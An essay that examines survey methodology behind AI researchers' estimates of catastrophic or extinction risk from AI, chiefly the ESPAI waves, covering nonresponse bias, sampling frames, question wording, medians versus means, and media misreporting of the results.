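# Nonresponse, sampling and question wording in surveys of AI researchers' catastrophe estimates

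## The surveys and their numbers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of large surveys of people who publish AI research. It covers when they expect machines to match human abilities and how well or badly they expect that to turn out. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In its best-known result, the median respondent in 2016, 2022 and 2023 gave advanced AI about a 5% chance of leading to human extinction or something comparably bad.

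Critics suspect that this number is a product of how the survey works rather than of what AI researchers believe. The organisers might have invited an unrepresentative group of people, or an unrepresentative group might have replied. The wording might have pushed answers up, or people might be bad at putting numbers on unlikely events. Even a survey that recorded researchers' opinions perfectly would not settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe, because the researchers could be wrong.

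The latest wave dates from 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the AI Impacts home page announcing it, sums up the respondents' outlook as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". All 1,580 had published at top AI venues. The page also calls the survey the largest of its time, which seems inconsistent with the 2,778 respondents it lists for 2023. The detailed figures below are older, from 2022 and 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023 about 35% of ESPAI respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic, and 38% said faster. The questions and respondents differed, so the gap doesn't measure a trend, but it is a reason not to read the 2023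 numbers as the field's opinion today.

### How the survey works

Grace's team lists everyone who published at certain venues in the previous year and writes to people on that list, called a sampling frame, individually instead of asking for volunteers. In 2016 and 2022 the names came from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the most prestigious machine learning conferences. For 2023 the team added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR).

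*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the October 2025 journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 waves, describes how the team ran the 2023 wave. They collected about 21,800 names from a list of papers and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of those addresses, 1,607 failed, which left 18,459 that worked. The team announced the survey in advance, sent invitations that gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", followed up with several reminders, and offered $50 or an equivalent reward for a questionnaire that took a median of 16 minutes. The 2,778 people who answered at least one question make up 15% of the working addresses, which is the response rate, and about 13% of all the names collected. Another 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing.

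| Year | Where the invited authors had published | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 352 | somewhat higher than in 2023 |
| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML (a random half of the authors) | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | "top AI venues" | 1,580 | – |

The team invited only half of the authors in 2022 because it was sharing its email addresses with another survey. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished, compared with only 73% in 2022, so a defence of the survey that relies on its high completion rate applies to 2023 but not to 2022.

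No respondent sees every question. At several points the software randomly assigns people to different topics, or to different wordings of the same question. This keeps the questionnaire short and lets the team test the effect of wording. Because assignment is random, the groups should hold similar opinions, so a large gap between their answers must come from the wording. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by wording when the thing being asked about stays the same.

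Random assignment has also confused readers, who see that any one question got far fewer answers than the survey had respondents and conclude that most people refused to answer. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace points out that the team never showed most respondents the question. The 2023 counts support this explanation, since the three direct questions about extinction drew 1,321, 661 and 655 answers, a total of 2,637, or 95% of everyone who took part.

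### Four questions about catastrophe

Nearly everyone who took the 2023 survey was asked about AI catastrophe twice. The first question, referred to here as the overall-impact question, came fairly early and concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the ESPAI's term for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

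Near the end, each person got one of three direct questions and typed in a probability:

- The general version concerned "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Disempowerment here means a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future.
- The control version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
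- The 100-year version was the general one with "within the next 100 years" at the end. The team added it in 2023.

The table compares the two years. The figures for the three direct questions come from the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), whose table of spreads covers only those questions. The standard deviation (SD) is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the mean. The interquartile range (IQR) is the distance between the answers one quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranking.

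| Question | Year | Number answering | Median | Mean | SD | IQR | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impact: "extremely bad" | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | – | – | 48% |
| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | – | – | 38% |
| General version | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 22.1 | 19 | – |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 | 19 | 47% |
| Control version | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 26.2 | 29 | – |
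| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 | 29 | 51% |
| 100-year version | 2022 | not asked | | | | | |
| | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 | 19.9 | 41% |

The general version of the question got almost the same answers from 1,321 people in 2023 as from 149 in 2022, so the small 2022 sample doesn't explain any error in the 5% figure. A larger sample can still be unrepresentative, though. If the same kind of person declines every year, the same error will recur and make the results look stable.

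In 2023, the mean for the control version was 3.2 points higher than the mean for the general version. That difference is nearly three times its standard error (about 1.2 points), so chance in the assignment is unlikely to explain it. The result is odd because losing control of AI systems is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, and the narrower event should get the lower number.

Between the 2022 and 2023 waves, the mean probability given to "extremely bad" on the overall-impact question fell from 14% to 9%. The share of people giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, a drop far too large to be sampling error given the number of respondents. The wider choice of venues is probably not the cause, since Grace and colleagues found that the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample answered much like the rest. Answers to the direct questions hardly changed over the same fourteen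 months, so whether researchers appear to have grown calmer depends on which question is used.

Not every survey found a median of 5%. Zhang and colleagues put the overall-impact question to NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2019, and 524 of the 2,652 people they contacted took part. The median for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 2%, even though the respondents came from the same two conferences and the response rate was similar.

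### Medians, means and round numbers

A median of 5% is compatible with a mean of 16%. The mean averages all the answers, so a few very high ones can raise it a lot without moving the median, which depends only on the middle of the ranked answers.

If eleven researchers answered 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 20, 50 and 80%, the median would be the sixth answer, 5%, and the mean would be 16.3% (179 divided by eleven). The two highest answers account for 130 of those 179 points. Raising the 80% answer to 100% would increase the mean to 18% and leave the median at 5%. Raising the 5% answer to 10% instead would double the median and increase the mean by less than half a percentage point.

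The published figures show that the real answers must have a similar shape. On the general version in 2023, half of the respondents gave 5% or less. Even if all of them had said exactly 5%, they would have contributed only 2.5 points to the mean of 16.2%. The upper half must therefore have contributed at least 13.7 points, which requires an average answer of 27% or more. So the 5% median falls between a large group that thinks the risk is very small and another large group that thinks it is serious, and does not reflect a consensus.

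Neither the 5% median nor the 16% mean is the single correct figure. The median describes a typical respondent, and a small group of alarmed people can't shift it much. The mean is the better summary for someone who wants to give weight to every opinion, including the extreme ones, but this also makes it more distorted if alarmed people were more eager to take the survey. The objection that a few enthusiasts skewed the result is therefore much stronger against the mean than against the median.

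Heaping complicates both. People who have to name a percentage usually write 0, 1, 5, 10 or 50 rather than numbers like 7 or 13, so the answers pile up on those values. The spreads in the table seem to reflect this. Quartiles of 1% and 20% would give an interquartile range of 19 points. Quartiles of 1% and 30% would give the 29 points of the control version, and quartiles of 0.1% and 20% would give the 19.9 of the 100-year version. Other pairs would also fit, but these are the natural ones.

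When many respondents give the same answer, the median moves in jumps. On the overall-impact question in 2023, 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. So about a fifth gave it at least 5% but less than 10%, and presumably most of them wrote 5. The median stays at 5% as long as the middle respondent is one of those who wrote 5, even if answers above or below 5% change. This is how the share giving at least 10% could fall by ten points between 2022 and 2023 without changing the median. It also makes the median's constancy since 2016 weaker evidence of stable opinion than it seems.

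A few answers could also have changed the median for the control version. That median is twice the general version's, although the share of respondents who gave 10% or more was only slightly higher, at 51.4% against 47%. About 340 of the 661 people who answered the control version gave 10% or more, and 331 is a bare majority. If ten of them had written 5 instead of 10, the median would have dropped below 10%. The share of respondents at or above a given threshold is much steadier than the median and is probably the better figure to quote.

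### How the result gets misreported

After the 2022 survey, a claim circulated that half of all AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that AI will drive humanity extinct. The claim is based on the median answer of 10% to the control version of the question, which was assigned to and answered by 162 NeurIPS and ICML authors. Their answers support only the narrower claim that at least half of these 162 people saw a 10% or greater chance that human inability to control AI would cause extinction or a comparably severe disempowerment.

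The sample size of 162, which critics often focus on, seems to be only a small part of what went wrong. A random sample of that size estimates a share near one half to within about eight percentage points either way. In 2023, 661 people answered the same version of the question, and 51% gave at least 10%. In 2022, 559 people answered the overall-impact question, and 48% gave at least 10%. So "about half gave at least 10%" fairly described the 2022 respondents on two different questions.

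The problems are in the rest of the sentence. It uses the result from the question wording that drew the highest answers and omits the general version, where the median was half as large. It mentions only "extinction", although the question also covered disempowerment. Applying the result to "AI researchers" assumes that the 83% of contacted authors who did not take the survey would have answered in the same way as the 17% who did. By late 2023 the claim was also out of date on the overall-impact question, where the share had fallen to 38%.

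News articles also misreported the 2023 results. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* gave 5% as the mean prediction for both the open-ended risk and the risk within 100 years, but the means were 16.2% and 14.4%. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reported a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The 5% was the median for the general version of the question, but the quoted wording describes the version about control, which had a median of 10%. The article also left out disempowerment and presented the middle of a very wide range of opinions as a single finding on which the researchers seem to agree.

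Citations can also overstate researchers' estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, cites a mean extinction risk of 14.4% within 100 years. The number is right for the 100-year version, but readers who don't see the 5% median will greatly overestimate how worried the typical researcher is, and will again think only of extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard University, reports the results briefly and accurately. It quotes the wording of the general version and gives the median, the mean and the number of people who answered.

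Grace and colleagues misstate one result in the text of the survey's paper. They write that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the version, estimated a "greater than 10%" chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, and IFLScience repeated the sentence. In the abstract they write "at least a 10% chance". The abstract must be right, because the median on the control version was exactly 10%, and it would have been higher if 51.4% of respondents to that version had gone above 10%. The difference in wording could matter quite a bit, since a great many respondents may have answered exactly 10%.

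### What the sceptics claim

Doubts about the 5% tend to combine three claims, any one of which could be true even if the other two are false.

One objection to these surveys is that the wrong people answered. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum post summarizing the results, a reader with the username lilly argued that many AI researchers aren't much concerned about the risks, so they may never have opened the survey, and they would have answered differently if they had. When an invited person doesn't take part, it is called unit nonresponse. Item nonresponse is when someone takes part but skips a question or leaves before reaching it. Nonresponse bias arises only when the people who answer hold different views from the people who don't, and since 85% didn't take part in 2023, that bias could be large. A related worry concerns the sampling frame. Authors at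 six venues may be the wrong experts to ask, even if all of them replied.

The answers certainly can depend on who is in the room. The Harvard study used a slightly altered form of the general version, with ranges to choose from instead of an empty box. Before the event began, the audience's median answer fell in the 40–60% range and its mean was 50.5%. These were people who had chosen to spend their time on a discussion of AI risk. Nobody recruited the ESPAI's respondents that way, but the comparison gives an idea of how far self-selection could push the number if there were enough of it. (The general version has become something of a standard. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports what happened when researchers put it to 241 language models, and sets their answers beside those of the 1,321 people from 2023.)

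**The question blurred different outcomes.** This would be a problem even if all 18,459 people had replied. Extinction means everyone is dead, while permanent disempowerment could leave many people alive but no longer deciding anything important. The overall-impact question gives one example of "extremely bad" but doesn't otherwise define it. Two researchers could both answer 5% with quite different futures in mind. Grace concedes in the AI Impacts FAQ that the results don't show how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the fraction is low. If it is low, the survey still measured something real, but the headlines mislabeled it.

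**The percentages do not express beliefs.** Most people have never worked out a probability for the end of humanity. A researcher asked for a percentage may write 5 to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", and might have given a number a thousand times smaller if the question had come in another form. The clustering of answers at round numbers is consistent with this, but equally consistent with ordinary rounding. Grace told *New Scientist*, in a remark reprinted in the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*, that the "general belief in a non-minuscule risk" matters more than the exact percentage. This answers the objection if people who write 5% would, on reflection, settle somewhere between 2% and 10%. It doesn't if they would settle on one in a million, because they would then no longer believe in a non-minuscule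 risk.

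## Who gets sampled and who counts as an AI expert

A survey of "AI researchers" involves three groups: the population, whose opinions the organisers want to describe; the sampling frame, which is the people they can invite; and the respondents, who answer. If the people missing from the sampling frame think differently from those in it, the result has a coverage error. This is separate from nonresponse bias, and sending more reminders does not fix it.

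Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the ESPAI in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). Dietterich is an AI researcher on any definition, so his absence from the results is nonresponse, whereas an engineer who trains large models at a company but has never published a paper is absent because the sampling frame includes only published researchers.

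No register of all AI researchers exists, so every survey team has to choose a population that roughly matches an available list. One advantage of conference author lists is that anyone can check who published, and the survey team can't add people it expects to agree with it. However, using these lists defines AI researchers as people who publish papers.

### What a list of authors includes and leaves out

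Grace's team invited authors regardless of seniority, so a doctoral student listed fifth on a single paper counts as much as the head of a large laboratory. Junior people presumably make up much of the list, since research groups put many students on their papers. The list also spans the whole field. Authors at NeurIPS or AAAI may work on optimisation theory, medical images or recommendation systems, and many of them will never have had a professional reason to think about human extinction.

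Nonresponse may tilt the group slightly further towards junior academics. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) compared respondents and nonrespondents to their 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors. Respondents had a lower h-index, a measure of how much a researcher has published and how often others cite that work, and were more likely to work at universities. The team saw no "concerning levels of response bias" overall, but it could compare only careers and demographics, not opinions about risk.

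The most important omission is probably AI company researchers whose work isn't published. People who study catastrophic risk professionally are also missing unless they publish at machine learning venues. Some authors drop out for practical reasons, such as an email address that no longer works.

Omissions from the list would move the median only if the omitted group were very large, very different from the respondents, or both. On the ESPAI's overall-impact question in 2023, 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. Suppose these respondents represent everyone on the list, and the omitted people make up a fraction *w* of the population. If a share *p* of the omitted people would give at least 10%, the share in the whole population is (1 − *w*) × 38% + *w* × *p*. If *w* is one fifth, *p* would have to be 98% to raise the median to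 10%, and fewer than 18% of the omitted people could give 5% or more if the median were to fall below 5%. If the list missed half the population, *p* would have to be only 62% to raise the median to 10%, and the median would fall below 5% if fewer than 42% of the omitted people gave 5% or more.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that there is "a real risk" of AI capabilities accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". A petition collects only people who agree with it, so nobody can work out from the signatures what share of employees are worried. Adding all 1,171 to the 18,459 people with working addresses in the 2023 ESPAI would raise the share giving at least 10% from 38% to about 42%, and the median would most likely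 stay at 5%. This assumes that none of the signatories was already on the list and that every one of them would have given at least 10%.

The ESPAI gives each researcher's answer equal weight. Readers interested mainly in the opinions of the few hundred people building the most advanced systems need a different sample, because the ESPAI provides little information about that group.

### Whether machine learning authors are the right experts

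Some critics would object that publishing on machine learning is not expertise in catastrophe, even if the list is a fair sample of the field. Whether AI causes human extinction depends partly on what future systems can do, which researchers know something about. It also depends on how companies use those systems, whether governments step in, and what a hostile system could achieve against armies and infrastructure. Work on image recognition teaches researchers little about these things. Researchers also lack the feedback that weather forecasters get, since they can't check a forecast of extinction against earlier cases.

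It isn't clear whether a lack of expertise would raise or lower the estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Greg Kestin and Nate Soares's study of a Harvard audience, suggests that researchers who appreciate the technical difficulties might give higher numbers. But they might also give lower ones, because they assume the problems are solvable or because people who expected disaster would have chosen other careers.

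The philosopher Émile Torres, whom the news site OODA Loop quotes in its coverage of the 2023 survey, doubts the value of expert surveys like these. The researchers' record on easier questions is too thin to settle the matter. The 2016 ESPAI respondents collectively gave AI an even chance of mastering Atari games by late 2033, but in March 2020 DeepMind published a system that beat the human benchmark. Their poker forecast was also about two years too late. Both examples are milestones that AI did reach, so they are bound to make the forecasts look slow. When Zhang and colleagues counted all the milestones, they found that the 2016 forecasts implied about four would be reached by January 2022, though anything from one to seven was consistent with the forecasts. Two were reached. This is a respectable result over six years, but it's weak evidence about forecasts of extinction.

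A more specific version of the objection is that most researchers haven't engaged with the arguments for worrying about AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people how well they knew various concepts, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. This is one of the basic reasons for expecting advanced AI to be dangerous, and 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name.

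The respondents who were least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned. Field takes this as a reason to explain AI safety better to other AI researchers. That would make sense if learning the arguments makes people worried, but the same pattern would appear if people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety. A single survey can't distinguish these explanations. The safety researchers in the sample were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts than the other respondents, so who looks like an expert depends on the subject.

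The usual reply is that the survey measures opinion in the field, not the truth about AI. Other survey teams say the same. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a group at University College London says its respondents' answers are valuable for showing how people close to the technology perceive its risks, not for "their predictive power".

I think this reply works, although it limits what anyone can do with the result.

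The 5% median can properly be cited against the claim that only outsiders worry about extinction. Grace's comment to reporters that most AI researchers "don't find it strongly implausible" that advanced AI destroys humanity is likewise a claim about what researchers believe. Citing the median as an estimate of the danger requires a further reason to trust the respondents. The objection that machine learning authors have no special insight into catastrophe applies as much to those who answered 0% as to those who answered 50%.

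Surveying risk specialists instead skews the sample towards higher estimates, because people who consider a risk negligible rarely make a career of working on it. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, polled attendees on the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the ESPAI's median. The attendees have probably thought about the subject far more than the average NeurIPS author, but treating them as the experts nearly guarantees a high estimate.

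Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked a larger panel of 272 international experts about 24 risks from AI. For 18 of them, the experts put the probability of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 at 10% or more. MIT Sloan calls the project a Delphi study, in which panel members usually answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between. The estimates look even more alarming because five years is a much shorter period than the ESPAI's questions cover, but the catastrophes included events that kill millions of people, a far lower bar than extinction.

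### Surveys that used other lists

Several other teams have surveyed AI researchers without using the ESPAI's list. A 2022 survey, reported in IFLScience's *A third of AI researchers think AI could cause catastrophic outcomes*, covered people who work on language processing, a branch of AI with its own conferences. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers, more than any wave of the ESPAI. Field drew mostly on NeurIPS authors, but also on about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and participants in an AI safety fellowship.

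| Survey | Who could answer | Answers | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2,652 NeurIPS and ICML authors | 524 (20%) | Divide 100% among five long-run effects of HLMI on humanity | Median for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)": 2% |
| Language-processing survey, 2022 | 6,323 researchers | 327 (5%) | Is it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century "on the level of all-out nuclear war"? | 36% agreed |
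| Field, 2025 | 1,090 people from several sources | 111 (10%) | "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% agreed |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2026 | AI researchers in more than 90 countries | Over 4,000 (about 4%) | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risks |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Summit attendees | 59 | "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" | Median 25% |
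| Harvard audience, March 2026 | About 180 people at a talk | 129 before the talk (72%), of whom 89 also answered afterwards | The ESPAI's general version, assuming largely unimpeded AI development, with seven ranges to choose from | Median of the 89 before the talk: 40–60% |

The results range from 2% to 77%, but most of them measure different things. The 3% from O'Donovan and colleagues is the share of respondents who named existential risk as their biggest worry, while the ESPAI's 5% is a probability of extinction. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction could easily worry more about misinformation, surveillance or job losses, because those seem far more likely or are already happening. Even if all 4,000 respondents believed in a 5% risk, the share naming existential risk first could still be 3%, or zero. The survey is good evidence that extinction isn't most researchers' biggest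 worry, but it doesn't support the subtitle of the Responsible AI UK article, which suggests that they aren't concerned about it.

That survey's response rate of about 4% means that the team must have approached roughly 100,000 people. Its list was much broader than the ESPAI's, but a much smaller fraction of the people on it replied, so the survey's size isn't very impressive either.

The language-processing survey is closer to the ESPAI in subject, but "plausible" has no fixed meaning. One researcher might call a 1% risk plausible, while another might require 20%. The scenario is also milder than extinction, since an all-out nuclear war could leave many survivors. Some respondents objected to the comparison with nuclear war and wrote that they would have agreed with a less extreme statement. According to IFLScience, the survey team concluded that 36% underestimates how many are seriously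 concerned about AI's negative impacts. That is a fair conclusion about serious concern, but the objections are not evidence that more than 36% find a catastrophe on that scale plausible.

The effect of the choice of statement is clearest in Field's survey, because the same people responded to both statements. In that survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". The two shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents agreed with both. A journalist could cite the first figure to show that the field is worried, or the second to show that it isn't.

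Sandle's November 2026 report of a majority for slowing or stopping frontier AI development raises the same difficulty. The majority can't be converted into a probability, because people can want a slowdown because they fear for jobs or distrust the companies, and people who see a 10% risk of extinction can oppose one because they think it would fail. Sandle takes the majority as a sign that unease has spread beyond safety campaigners. That is plausible, but depends on how many of the respondents were such campaigners.

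### Separating the list from the question

To isolate the effect of who is sampled, surveys must use the same wording. The Harvard study allows this comparison for one question. In March 2026 Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke about the book at a public event. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 people in the main analysis agreed with a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The identical sentence drew agreement from 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

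Opinions may have changed between 2023 and 2026, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points between two groups at the same university. Most of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend. Knowledge of the subject doesn't seem to explain the audience's high estimates, since people who had read a great deal about AI risk started out with about the same estimates as people who had read little.

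The event also shows that a high response rate doesn't guarantee a representative sample. About 72% of the people in the room completed the first questionnaire, nearly five times the ESPAI's rate, but they had already selected themselves by coming to hear a talk about extinction. Full participation would only have given a more accurate picture of the attendees. Nobody could volunteer for the ESPAI's list, but the survey's response rate was low enough to allow a lot of self-selection among the people invited.

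The audience's median of 40–60% reflects more than self-selection. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside intervention, which probably raised the estimates. The labels on the answer ranges, such as "roughly a coin flip", may also have affected them.

A mixed list can cause a smaller version of the same problem. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), safety researchers in Field's survey averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The safety researchers' averages on all nine statements are multiples of one seventh, so they almost certainly come from seven people. Without those seven, the overall average would rise slightly, from 3.13 to between 3.2 and 3.3. The change would have been large if the sample had included a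 few dozen safety researchers.

The safety leaders' poll differs from the ESPAI in both its respondents and its question. Its respondents belong to a field that attracts worried people, and its question covered extinction or disempowerment from any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics. The question also covered only the period up to 2100, which should have lowered the answers. The gap between 25% and 5% is so large that the choice of respondents must account for much of it, but the exact share is unknown.

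### The survey that is hardest to explain away

The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues found a median of 2%, while the ESPAI waves before and after it found 5%. The lower figure is hard to dismiss because the survey's list and question were both close to the ESPAI's. Hostility among the organisers can't explain it either, since two members of the team, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, had co-written the paper on the 2016 ESPAI.

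Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A median of 2% means that fewer than half of the 373 people who answered the question gave 5% or more, compared with 58% of 2,704 people in the 2023 ESPAI. Even a gap of eight points is nearly three times the standard error for samples of these sizes. The actual gap may not be much larger, because heaping (the clustering of answers at round numbers) lets a small shift in responses move the median from one round number to another, and eight points is only about 30 of the 373 people.

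The definition of HLMI might have made a difference. Zhang's team asked new respondents about machines that can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. The ESPAI's definition covers every task, which sounds more threatening. But the team also gave the original definition to people it recontacted from the 2016 survey. The two groups did not differ significantly in how good or bad they expected the overall impact to be. This is only weak evidence against the definition as an explanation, because the recontacted group was small and an average over all five outcomes may miss a difference in the worst one.

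A fair number of respondents also didn't answer this question. At most 84 of the 373 answers came from the recontacted group, so 289 to 373 of the 524 new respondents (55% to 71%) answered it. In the 2023 ESPAI the figure was 97%. Some of Zhang's respondents may never have seen the question, because a technical error removed parts of the questionnaire for some of the sample, and the team had to send a corrected version in March 2020. Missing answers don't necessarily lower the median, however. In the 2022 ESPAI only 76% of respondents answered the question, and the median was still 5%.

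Researchers could simply have become less worried between 2016 and 2019, then more worried again by the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Nothing rules this out, but the rest of the answers hardly changed between 2016 and 2019. On a scale where "on balance good" counts as 1 and "more or less neutral" as 0, the average expected impact was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

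None of these explanations is convincing alone, and several small differences may have added up. Still, two competent teams surveyed authors from the same conferences, asked them nearly the same question, and got medians of 2% and 5%. AI Impacts describes the 5% finding as robust across questions, and within the ESPAI it mostly is. It is less robust across surveys, at least for the overall-impact question, the only one of the ESPAI's catastrophe questions that Zhang's team asked. For that question, "somewhere between 2% and 5%" describes the typical author's answer better than 5% does. Even 2% is hard to reconcile with the belief that the typical researcher considers the risk negligible.

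## How much selective response it would take to change the result

Selective response is another possible reason why the median was 2% in the survey by Zhang's team and 5% in the ESPAI. In 2023, 85% of the people Grace's team reached didn't take the survey. Nobody knows what they would have answered, but it is possible to calculate how much their answers would have to differ from the respondents' to change the result. A small difference would move the median, but only an enormous one could eliminate the large minority who see a serious risk.

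### Why a low response rate does not create bias by itself

Suppose 400 of 1,000 researchers are worried, meaning that they would give catastrophe a probability of at least 5%. If 15% of the worried researchers and 15% of the others answer a survey, 60 of the 150 respondents will be worried, which is the correct share, 40%. If only 1.5% of each group answer, 6 of the 15 respondents will be worried, which is still 40%. A sample that small could easily be wrong by chance, but it wouldn't be biased in either direction.

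Now suppose that 20% of the worried researchers answer and only 10% of the others. The survey gets 80 worried respondents and 60 unworried ones, so the worried share is 57%, or 17 points too high. Tripling both rates, to 60% and 30%, gives 240 and 180 respondents, so the share is still 57%. The error stays the same because worried researchers are still twice as likely to answer.

The general formula for the error in a mean is:

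bias ≈ Cov(*p*, *y*) / *r*

Here *y* is the answer a person would give, *p* is that person's chance of responding, and *r* is the average of *p*, or the expected response rate. The covariance, Cov(*p*, *y*), measures how much *p* and *y* rise and fall together, and is zero if they are unrelated. Each person counts towards the respondents' mean in proportion to *p*, so that mean is roughly the average of *p* × *y*, divided by *r*. The average of *p* × *y* equals *r* times the true mean, plus the covariance, so the respondents' mean is roughly the true mean plus Cov(*p*, *y*) / *r*.

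When a survey estimates the share of people who are worried, *y* is 1 for worried people and 0 for everyone else. If 20% of the worried and 10% of the others respond, the average of *p* × *y* is 0.08 and the overall response rate *r* is 0.14. The covariance is 0.08 − 0.14 × 0.4 = 0.024, where 0.4 is the actual share of worried people. Dividing the covariance by *r* gives the same 17 points.

The response rate still matters, because at a low rate even a weak link between opinion and participation can cause a large error. If *ρ* is the correlation between people's opinions and whether they take the survey, *σ* is the standard deviation of the opinions, and *r* is the response rate, the bias equals *ρσ*√((1 − *r*)/*r*). The square root is about 2.4 at a response rate of 15% and 0.65 at 70%, so the same correlation causes about 3.6 times as much bias at the lower rate.

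Response rates predict nonresponse bias poorly. The standard references are Robert Groves's 2006 review and his 2008 meta-analysis with Emilia Peytcheva. In *Issues Facing the Field* (2008), Frauke Kreuter, Roger Tourangeau and many other survey methodologists call nonresponse rates "poor indicators of nonresponse error", although both survey researchers and the public have learned to treat response rates as a measure of quality. The National Academies found no proof that raising a survey's response rate automatically reduces bias, and warned that extraordinary efforts to recruit reluctant people may increase it on some questions. That could happen in the ESPAI if, for example, a $50 reward attracted students but not well-paid company researchers.

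Groves and Peytcheva also found that a survey's sponsor and format affect the bias, which is smaller in questionnaires that people fill in themselves than in interviews. The ESPAI is a questionnaire of this kind, so its format counts in its favour. Its sponsor may not, since some researchers know AI Impacts for its interest in AI risk.

Bias can also vary a lot between questions in the same survey. The Pew Research Center found that American polls with low response rates were badly wrong about volunteering but not about party allegiance or religion. Phone polls overstated the share of adults who had taken part in a sports or recreation organisation in the past year by about 16 points. Presumably, people who join organisations are also more willing to answer surveys. The bias in the ESPAI depends on whether worry about AI is more like volunteering or religion in this respect, which can't be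 determined from the response rate.

For the same reason, it is only slightly reassuring that 15% is a normal response rate. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. This is good evidence that the team didn't recruit poorly, but a survey with a typical response rate can still be badly biased.

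### The worst case

One way to handle the missing answers is to calculate the lowest and highest shares they could produce. On the overall-impact question in 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5%. The response rate was 15%, so if every nonrespondent would have given less than 5%, the share among everyone contacted would be 15% × 57.8%, or 8.7%. If every nonrespondent would have given at least 5%, the share would be 8.7% + 85%, or 93.7%. For a probability of at least 10%, which 38% of respondents gave, the same calculation gives a range from 5.7% to 90.7%.

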